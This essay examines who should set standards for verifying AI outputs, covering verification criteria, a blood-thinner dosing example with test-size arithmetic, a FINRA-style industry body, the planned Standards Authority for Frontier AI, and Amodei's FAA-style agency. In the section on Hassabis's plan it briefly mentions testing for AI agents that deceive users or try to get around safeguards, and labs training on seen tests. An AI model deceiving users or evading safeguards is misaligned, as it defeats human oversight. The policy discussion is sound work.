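# Who should set the standards for verifying AI outputs, and why agreement on them is hard to reach

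## What it means to verify an AI output, and what a standard has to settle

Verification means checking something against a stated requirement. An accountant verifies a set of books against accounting rules, and a building inspector verifies wiring against an electrical code. With artificial intelligence (AI), the check may apply to a single output, such as an answer, a computer program, a mathematical proof or an action that an AI agent takes on someone's behalf. It may also apply to the system that produced the output. Many plans for relying on AI assume that its outputs will pass some check before anyone acts on them.

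If people are to trust AI output because somebody checks it, somebody has to decide what counts as a check. Good design, the hope behind the phrase "exquisite architectures and standards", helps but does not settle who chooses the requirement or how many errors are too many. The main candidates to make these decisions are a body funded by the AI industry, a government agency, the established standards organisations, and private verifiers that compete under licence. Another proposal would have small computer programs check proofs against public specifications, which state precisely what an output or system must satisfy.

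### One output or the whole system

Some outputs include everything needed to check them. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The solutions included machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes. In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) writes that it is easy to verify that a sudoku solution is valid or that code passes a specific test, but hard to verify that an academic paper is good or that code fulfils its specification. A specification is harder to check than a test because it covers every case the code might meet.

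Other properties belong to the system, and one good output is poor evidence of them. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of task, AI model and set-up three times each, using six document tasks from financial services, and judged the results against two standards. The "demonstration bar" required one correct run on one case. The "production bar" required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, the same answer to the same input, quotations that appear in the source document, and stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the 72 combinations, 57 met the demonstration bar and 32 met the production bar. Ahuja says that three of the four production criteria cannot be observed from a single output. This is slightly overstated for quotations, since a reader can check a quotation in one output, but that check does not show how often the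 system's quotations are false. The thresholds are one practitioner's view, and most of the documents were synthetic.

Verifying a system also means checking the safeguards around it, as well as its behaviour. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, distinguish controls from tests. A control is an organisational safeguard, such as a procedure that lets a human operator take over from the AI at any time. A test measures what the system does, such as whether its confidence scores match its actual accuracy. Either may apply to the data, the model, the developer's processes or the finished product.

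This distinction matters in practice when an agent takes actions. Checking a payment after it has left the account is too late, so the user needs either a check before each action or good evidence about the agent as a whole.

### The six choices

Anyone who writes a standard for verification has to make six choices:

1. the property wanted, meaning what should be true of the output or the system;
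2. the specification of that property, in exact words, numbers or code;
3. the evidence accepted, such as tests, trials, records or proofs;
4. the pass mark, meaning how much evidence is enough and how many failures are too many;
5. who checks;
6. what follows from failure.

The specification, the evidence accepted and the pass mark together make up the verification criteria. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, the law professor Christopher Yoo (2026) names five components of an AI standard: performance requirements, disclosure of training data, validation methods, protection against attacks, and acceptable levels of risk. These fit mostly within the first four choices. Yoo leaves out who checks and what happens after a failure, perhaps because he writes mainly about companies that build on one another's products. Those companies can settle both points by contract, but a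 patient or a bystander has no contract with the developer.

### An AI that recommends drug doses

Suppose a company builds an AI that recommends doses of a blood thinner to hospital doctors. Too high a dose can cause bleeding, and too low a dose can let a clot form.

The hospital first has to say which property it wants. It could ask that the tool avoid dangerous doses, that it match what a specialist would prescribe, or that patients do better when their doctors use it. A tool can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a tool that always suggests a cautiously low dose might hardly ever cause a bleed but still fail to prevent fatal clots.

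Suppose the hospital wants the tool to avoid doses that are dangerously high or low. The specification then has to define "dangerous" exactly, perhaps as more than 25% away from the dose a published table gives for the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines. A simple program could check every recommendation against that rule. But if the table covered every patient, the hospital would hardly need the AI, and a recommendation that satisfies the rule can still do harm if the weight on file is wrong. Specifications for much simpler software can have similar gaps. For example, a sorting program that returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output be in order. The specification could instead rely on the judgement of a panel of pharmacists, which would cover the unusual patients, but two panels may disagree.

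As evidence, the company could offer results from old patient records, simulated patients, or a trial on the wards. Old records contain the doses that doctors chose, which were not always the right ones. For simulated patients the right dose is known, but their cases are tidier than real ones. A trial comes closest to actual use, but it is slow and exposes patients to the tool's mistakes. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) finds that the field lacks a framework for classifying the strength of different kinds of verification evidence, and offers a first attempt that puts continuous monitoring in real use at the top.

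Tests also depend on a correct answer key. In Ahuja's study, the key for one case was wrong. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and another got full marks for an answer that contained the same mistake as the key. The automated checks all missed the error, which was noticed only because a result looked implausible. Where the key is an expert's judgement, as it often would be with doses, there may be no independent way to catch such a mistake.

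Setting the pass mark takes some arithmetic. Suppose the hospital runs n independent test cases and finds no dangerous dose. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

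Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster with a procedure. Drug-safety specialists also use it to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, and regulators require this, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The table applies the rule to the dosing tool, assuming an expert needs ten minutes to establish the right answer for each case.

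| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500,000 |

The choice of pass mark also affects which companies can afford to comply. Five hundred hours is about three months' work for one person, which a small company can pay for, but 500,000 hours is about 250 years' work, which only a very large company could consider paying for.

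In practice the burden is heavier than the table suggests. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, its true rate must be about 1 in 28,000, which is far better than the rate the developer wants to claim. If the standard allows one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes roughly 4,750 cases. If it requires the same assurance separately for each of ten groups of patients, 3,000 cases become 30,000. Which groups to protect is a question of fairness, and measures of fairness can conflict. A new version of the model may also have to be tested from scratch, and Taylor describes frontier AI, the most capable general models, as a process that ships every six months.

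Finding no errors also means little if the testers would have missed them. When researchers report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough their detection methods were, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

None of this determines what the pass mark should be. Yoo, following Australia's Productivity Commission, argues that an AI's risk should be compared with what would happen without the AI, not with zero risk. If doctors working alone prescribe a dangerous dose one time in 200, a tool that errs one time in 1,000 is an improvement, and a pass mark of one in a million would prevent hospitals from using it. This seems right, but it does not settle how to weigh errors affecting patients whom a doctor would have treated correctly. Scale also matters, since Yoo notes that a model with 99.999% accuracy still errs once in 100,000 times on average.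 At that rate, a tool giving a million recommendations a day would make about ten errors daily.

A standard also has to settle who does the checking. The company knows the tool best but has the most to gain from a pass. The hospital has the patients but may lack the expertise. An outside laboratory costs money and needs access. Having the AI check its own output is cheap, but *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that self-verification cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, and that even a perfect check of correctness would leave nobody accountable. Ahuja tried a version in which the tool re-read and corrected its own output. It took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

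Finally, a standard has to settle what happens after a failure. When a single recommendation fails, the software can withhold it, show a warning or call a pharmacist. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* benchmarked six reliability methods and found that voting among outputs and self-correction only held back doubtful results and did not recover accuracy. The patient still needs a dose when a recommendation is withheld, so the hospital still needs the pharmacist. When the tool as a whole fails, there has to be a consequence for the pass mark to be binding, such as a retest, withdrawal from the wards, a fine or compensation.

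### Writing the standard, doing the check, checking the checker

In established industries, different organisations usually do these jobs. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the IEEE, an engineers' association, writes and publishes agreed technical requirements. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets those requirements, and the maker or a third party may carry it out. Accreditation is official confirmation that a checker is competent. For the dosing tool, a committee of pharmacists and engineers might write the standard, a laboratory might run the 3,000 cases, and an accreditation body would already have examined the laboratory's staff and methods.

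The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, uses this machinery. Buscemi and colleagues describe the Act's two routes for high-risk systems: internal control by the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, or assessment by a "notified body", an outside organisation that a member state has designated. The Act's demands are broad, for instance that data be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Buscemi and colleagues sort these demands into eleven requirements and break each into concrete checks, but say other breakdowns would be reasonable. So whoever turns the legal phrases into tests makes many of the six choices.

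Most technical standards begin as voluntary documents, which can gain force in several ways. Ahuja published his production bar so that others could dispute it, and he does not claim that it is even a voluntary standard.

Legislators can give a standard legal effect. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance some other way.

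Large buyers can make verification a condition of purchase. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, wants federal agencies to require AI suppliers to state which constraints they checked, by what method and within what margin of uncertainty. He calls federal purchasing the fastest lever available. His precedent is FIPS 140, a US federal standard for cryptographic modules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has run the validation programme since 1995, and Taylor credits it with building the market for trustworthy modules.

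Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, when a company has not met a standard. Courts can punish people who skip a check. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations that an AI had invented. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) reads the case as placing responsibility on the lawyer rather than the AI system. The court did not need an AI standard to sanction the lawyers, because they already had a duty to check what they file. Where a published standard exists, a judge may ask whether a hospital that ignored it took reasonable care.

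Yoo values voluntary standards because users can choose among them and because they can change with the technology, though he concedes that industry may capture the process or race to the bottom. Voluntary standards lose some of that flexibility once a law or a dominant buyer adopts one of them.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

AI output is growing faster than the capacity to check it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost of verifying is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result was right, divided by the expert's stock of experience. More computing power therefore lowers the cost of automating but has no direct effect on the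 cost of verifying. In the model, companies automate a task when doing so costs less than a human wage, and people can afford to verify it when checking costs less than the budget for it. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the difference between the share of tasks that meet the first condition and the share that meet the second. Within the gap, companies have an incentive to use AI output unchecked, especially where they do not pay for failures. Greater liability leads companies in the model to spend more on verification.

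This is theory, and the widening gap follows largely from the assumption that checking stays limited by human time. The available figures, many of them from academic publishing, fit the model but don't prove all of it. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026), though some of that increase must reflect the growth of the field. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who started using language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on field and background. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if each author produces k times as many papers and the number of reviewers stays fixed, the checking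 available per paper falls to roughly 1/k of its earlier level.

Reviewers already miss problems they could in principle catch. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that at least 50 of 300 examined submissions to another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026, contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had not noticed. Software has the same problem. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that companies now generate more code than any individual can realistically audit, and that "often, the code ships anyway".

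Cunningham is more hopeful and expects AI to make checking easier too. He thinks language models may turn out to be better at reviewing work than at writing it, and he expects documents to come with a list of properties that other models have verified. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. This is much less of a concern with a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems deliver such proofs along with their answers.

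Requirements on the AI tool can also reduce the human work. In Ahuja's study, a reviewer had to inspect all the output of a tool that stated no confidence, but only about 49% of the output of one that had to cite its sources and state its confidence. Residual errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. Even when checking takes less work, someone still has to decide what to check for. A program that could check a million doses overnight would still depend on its authors' definition of a dangerous dose.

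## The case for an industry-funded body under government oversight

At a lunch during the G7 summit in Evian, France, on June 17, 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies asked governments to support a common body that would write standards for their industry. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, calling for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Amodei wanted to leave China out of the cooperation, according to *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026).

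Part of the motive is commercial, since a company that faces the same rules everywhere can sell the same product everywhere. Another motive arose that summer, when a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, limited its next model at launch to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the government had overreacted to the safety problems it found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By July, the leading labs were comparing a standards body with improvised government orders, and a predictable procedure looked attractive.

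### What Hassabis proposes

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Hassabis asks the United States to set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules under government supervision. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. He wants tests that are "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", and he thinks frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

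The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. Hassabis went further in his interview with Axios than in the essay. He described a board on which independent members would outnumber people from industry and government, and would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

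Most of the money would come from the companies. Hassabis's reasons are that the body must attract world-class staff and that large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power. The sums could be large. In the dosing tool example, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 100,000 took 50,000 hours of expert time. The same arithmetic applies to testing how often a model's safeguards fail. If human experts had to judge every case within a month, the body would need about 300 of them working full time.

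A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The body would choose the benchmarks and update them regularly. Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. This spares small developers an expensive process, but if the thresholds rise as AI improves, a model that needed testing one year may be exempt the next, although it is no less dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have today's cyber capabilities, and graver biological and nuclear ones. Thresholds that follow the leading labs might miss those models, which a threshold fixed to a dangerous capability would cover.

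At first, labs would voluntarily share their models with the body "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a lab could hand over its model two days before launch and still follow the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment.

The tests would look for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that an AI agent deceives its users or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would revise them perhaps every quarter and retire any that had become too easy. It would write the first tests in consultation with the labs, and later build its own "held-out" tests, which the labs would not see in advance. A lab that has seen a test can train its model on it, deliberately or not, and the score then shows little about how the model handles anything else.

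Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", frontier models, including foreign and open-source ones, would have to pass it before companies could deploy them in the US. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs.

Hassabis addresses most of the six choices involved in any verification standard, at least in outline, but he gives no pass mark. Setting one is hard because a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and those who attack it. A simple rule that fails any model with this capability would keep every leading model off the market. The pass mark presumably has to apply to the safeguards around the capability, and someone must then decide how often those safeguards may fail.

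The plan also covers only a small part of what people might want verified. The AI that recommends blood-thinner doses would probably fall below the frontier thresholds. Even if a frontier model powered it, the body would test whether that model could help someone develop biological weapons and would have no reason to check the doses.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit organisation funded by fees from the firms it regulates. It writes rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its authority comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so a firm that dislikes the rules cannot leave and keep trading.

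The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. When FINRA wants a new rule, it files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and, for most major changes, decides whether to approve it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

When FINRA's staff suspect a violation, they bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a higher council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Expulsion is the heaviest penalty because a firm must be a member to do most of its business.

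Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Utah, has challenged this power in court. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered its expulsion for misusing customers' money and charging unreasonable fees, and Alpine appealed within FINRA. The following year FINRA's staff accused the firm of continuing the same conduct and opened a fast-track case that could have expelled it immediately. Alpine asked a federal court to stop that case, arguing that FINRA, a private organisation, was exercising government power without enough government control, and that the Constitution requires the government to appoint officials who hold such power.

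In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to halt FINRA's case against Alpine, but barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine had missed the deadline for seeking review. The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may help exercise government power only if a government agency keeps control. An immediate expulsion would probably have destroyed the firm before the SEC could review the case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left the ruling in place and sent the firm's broader claims back to the trial court. The appeals court decided only whether to give Alpine temporary protection, so its ruling does not finally settle whether FINRA's structure is constitutional.

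An AI body's most important power would be refusing to pass a model. If a refusal took effect at once and the company objected, a court might find that a private organisation had used government power without review, but if the refusal had to wait for a federal agency's review, the model might stay on sale in the meantime. Congress could avoid the problem by having the private body run the tests and a federal agency make the final decision quickly. The Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* supports that division of work. The court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. But the agency would need enough experts to judge the test results, and one attraction of an industry-funded body was that the government would not have to find them.

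### From the essay to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The essay won support quickly. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its endorsers, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, generally opposes technology regulation but preferred the proposal to direct government control. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the three lab heads all wanted outside testing before release and a US-led system. They disagreed over who should have the final word. Amodei preferred a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, while Altman preferred an international forum.

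The administration was already considering something similar. Claims Journal reported on July 20 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, though it was unclear who would fund it or what the SEC's role would be. The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, names Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, as another opponent, and adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree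 on standards among themselves before the government did more.

On September 9 OpenAI promised to work on standards with other frontier labs "with or without government support". On September 15 it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

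李 gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to do more. Its director had also left in July, after about three months in the post.

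The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and the most detailed accounts of it still date from September. They describe a body much weaker than FINRA and weaker than the one Hassabis asked for.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's essay | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokerage firms, by law | Frontier labs, first by choice and later as a condition of US deployment | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers not expected in the first round |
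| Government role | SEC supervises and can change the rules | Federal oversight, by an agency he does not name | None planned |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion | No access to the US market | No enforcement powers announced |

The loss of government oversight affects the tests as well as the penalties. Hassabis wanted federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to help with tests that bear on national security. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that the findings, unlike those of FINRA's examiners, could be secrets worth stealing. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations while federal oversight still seemed likely, they proposed that a small group of cleared intelligence officials help improve the tests without writing them. The body would publish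 its ratings, give detailed findings to the lab concerned, and keep the most dangerous details classified. A purely private authority could publish ratings, but it would need the government's cooperation to handle classified findings.

### Can the companies pay for the body without controlling it?

Nguyen and colleagues worry about the precedent of credit rating. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the 2008 financial crisis destroyed much of the public's trust in the ratings. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, argues that companies that may gain from weak oversight should not write their own rules, and says that developers have weakened their safety commitments over the past year.

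FINRA's record gives critics some evidence. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who says that fines are too low and that some large firms find occasional fines cheaper than compliance. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label firms as high-risk, it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises firms that bring securities lawsuits, so it has reasons to find fault, but Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss. If a company gains G by breaking a rule and has a probability q of paying a fine F, the fine deters it only when q × F exceeds G. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $200 million to a lab, and the chance of a penalty is one half. The fine must then exceed $400 million to deter the lab. Few industry bodies would impose that on a company that funds them, which is why control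 over market access matters so much in Hassabis's plan.

Supporters reply that independent people can govern an industry-funded body. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry, and Hassabis wants an independent majority too. This helps, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members may develop their own conflicts of interest over time. The shortage of experts makes this more likely in AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the labs or recently did. According to 李, one candidate for scientific adviser to the new authority sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he also advises the government's testing centre.

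Nguyen and colleagues would rely less on the board and more on restricting what AI companies' money funds. They divide the work into writing the specifications, building the testing equipment and evaluating the models. No money from AI companies would go to the people who define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would evaluate the models, for example the research organisation RAND together with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

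Limiting what companies pay for seems to be the best answer to the problem of capture. A company gains little influence over a test by paying for the computers that run it, but could gain a great deal by paying the people who choose the pass mark. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also suggests that auditors report more honestly when the firms they inspect neither choose nor pay them. But the proposal departs from FINRA, which uses its members' fees to write rules, examine firms and punish them. It also needs neutral funding, and Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a source.

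Their other safeguard is to tie funding to access. Labs now usually decide for each release what outsiders may see, so a lab could punish a critical evaluator by withholding the next model. A multi-year contract would cover both funding and access to models, including those used only internally, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either.

### Who is left out

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the dispute is over "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process requires. Start-ups would have to find the money to hire them.

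The exemption for models below the frontier removes much of the worry about cost, but it does less for a company that expects to reach the frontier later. By then the three founders may have settled the tests, the evidence and the qualifications of auditors around their own way of working. For example, a lab that runs its model on its own servers can easily follow a rule that it must monitor every user's conversations, but an open-source developer could comply only by no longer letting people download its model. The board seats that Hassabis would reserve for open-source developers are therefore worth more to them than the exemption, provided the seats come with votes on the specifications. The new authority's plans, as 李 describes them, leave membership undecided, and some people in the industry fear that open-source developers will have difficulty taking part.

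Leaving companies out would also reduce safety. If Meta or a Chinese lab releases a model as capable as those the authority tests, users face much the same risks whether or not the developer is a member. To address this, Hassabis proposed making the test a condition of entry to the US market. Kahn thinks this could lead the body to set standards for the world, much as many countries rely on US drug approvals. He notes that the requirement would still not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

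Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American industry body as their standard setter, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. They also want protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights, because people concerned mainly about jobs or privacy have little reason to trust a body that tests only for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Brookings, which counts Google and Meta among its general donors, goes further and wants the standards to cover how AI companies treat competitors, including whether they give other developers fair access to models and computing power. That would directly address Gomez's complaint, but it would also require a new testing body to handle disputes over competition policy that have little to do with whether a model is safe.

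### When voluntary rules become binding

Hassabis sensibly favors starting with voluntary review because nobody yet knows how to measure the dangers of a frontier model well, and a compulsory test that measures the wrong thing could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the science is immature. They suggest certifying a lab's processes and continuous monitoring, since a result for one version of a model soon goes out of date. They also suggest telling the public that confidence in early evaluations is only provisional.

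The plan's weakness is that nothing requires the move to the second, mandatory stage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic argument but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory, with independent audits. Hassabis makes the change depend on the protocol proving itself but doesn't say who would judge that or by when, and the labs that had been volunteering would have an interest in the decision.

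The US electricity grid shows how long the move from voluntary to binding standards can take. The industry's reliability council, founded in 1968, wrote standards that power companies followed voluntarily for decades. In 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated the standards. Congress made the standards enforceable only after the blackout, in a 2005 law, and the first binding ones took effect in 2007. The voluntary years were useful because they produced standards that a regulator could adopt.

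Brookings argues that without enforcement a standard is only a suggestion. It recommends that the G7 accept the companies' offer but include governments and civil society and make the result binding. It cites two precedents, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee. The G7 set up the task force in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, and it blacklists countries that do not comply. The Basel Committee writes capital standards for banks. Brookings says that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 crisis, but central bank governors from the larger Group of Ten founded it in 1974, and the crisis led to Basel III, its third set of capital standards. The committee took until 1988 to agree its first capital standard, which makes it a less encouraging precedent for setting standards quickly. It still supports the argument for enforcement, because the committee has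 no legal power and relies on national regulators to make its standards binding on banks.

### Whether securities law can support an AI body

The administration's plan would have placed the AI regulator under the SEC. Kahn explains this by saying that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That claim is too strong, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for the futures industry and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the grid standards described above. Each agency has its role because Congress passed a law for that particular industry.

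The SEC's authority likewise covers exchanges, brokers and other participants in securities markets. An AI model is not a security, and releasing one does not make a company a broker. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in July, though Claims Journal reported that they were considering selling shares to the public. A listing would oblige them to tell investors about serious risks, but it would not give the SEC the power to decide whether a model may go on sale. A compulsory system therefore almost certainly needs a new law, and Congress could use that law to give the job to an agency that knows more about AI than the SEC does.

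A voluntary body needs no such law, so its founders can begin at once. They could sign contracts with one another, and large customers could refuse to buy models that had not passed the body's tests. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom", in which each lab cuts corners because its rivals do. Agreed tests would help prevent this even if no government enforced them, as long as each lab could see that the others were complying.

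US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so three leading companies that agreed to slow down and delay their models could be sued even if their motives were good. Courts have sometimes set aside antitrust claims in the securities industry because the SEC was actively supervising the conduct. An authority with no government supervisor could not rely on that argument. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, sees a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies within a system of public oversight. Writing common tests and incident reports would fit that role, and the labs could start on both now, but they would still need the government for the power to halt a release or slow the whole industry.

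## The case for a government agency that can block a release

Supporters of a government agency argue that when a risk falls on everyone, only an authority that answers to voters has the legitimacy to set the pass mark. A hospital considering a dosing tool can read the test results and turn the tool down, but someone who falls ill in an epidemic that a terrorist started with an AI's help had no say in how often the model's safeguards could fail.

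The economic argument is that a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost society more than that. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion and removes a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It saves society $10 billion on average, so it is worth buying. But a company worth $200 billion can lose at most $200 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $2 billion on average, less than the safeguard costs.

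Supporters also say that a standard has force only if someone can block a product that fails it. This slightly overstates the case, since large buyers and insurers can also enforce standards. But they mostly protect themselves, and a model that endangers strangers may suit its buyers well. The power to block a release matters most for models that anyone can download, because no one can recall the copies.

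### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a week before the lunch in Evian. He compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers design them badly. He wants regulation modelled on agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

He had previously favoured laws that only required labs to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and he feared that early rules would miss the worst of them. He had also learned from Anthropic's voluntary safety rules that requirements of little value can take up 95% of the effort. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

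Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if a model posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

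Amodei's essay is unclear about whether the lab must prove that a model is safe or the government must prove that it is too risky. In one sentence he says that a model should be blocked from release if it does not "meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden on the lab. But his list of proposals lets the government act once someone has determined that the risk is unacceptable. The FAA puts the burden on the manufacturer. No airline may fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, so the aircraft stays grounded while its safety is in doubt.

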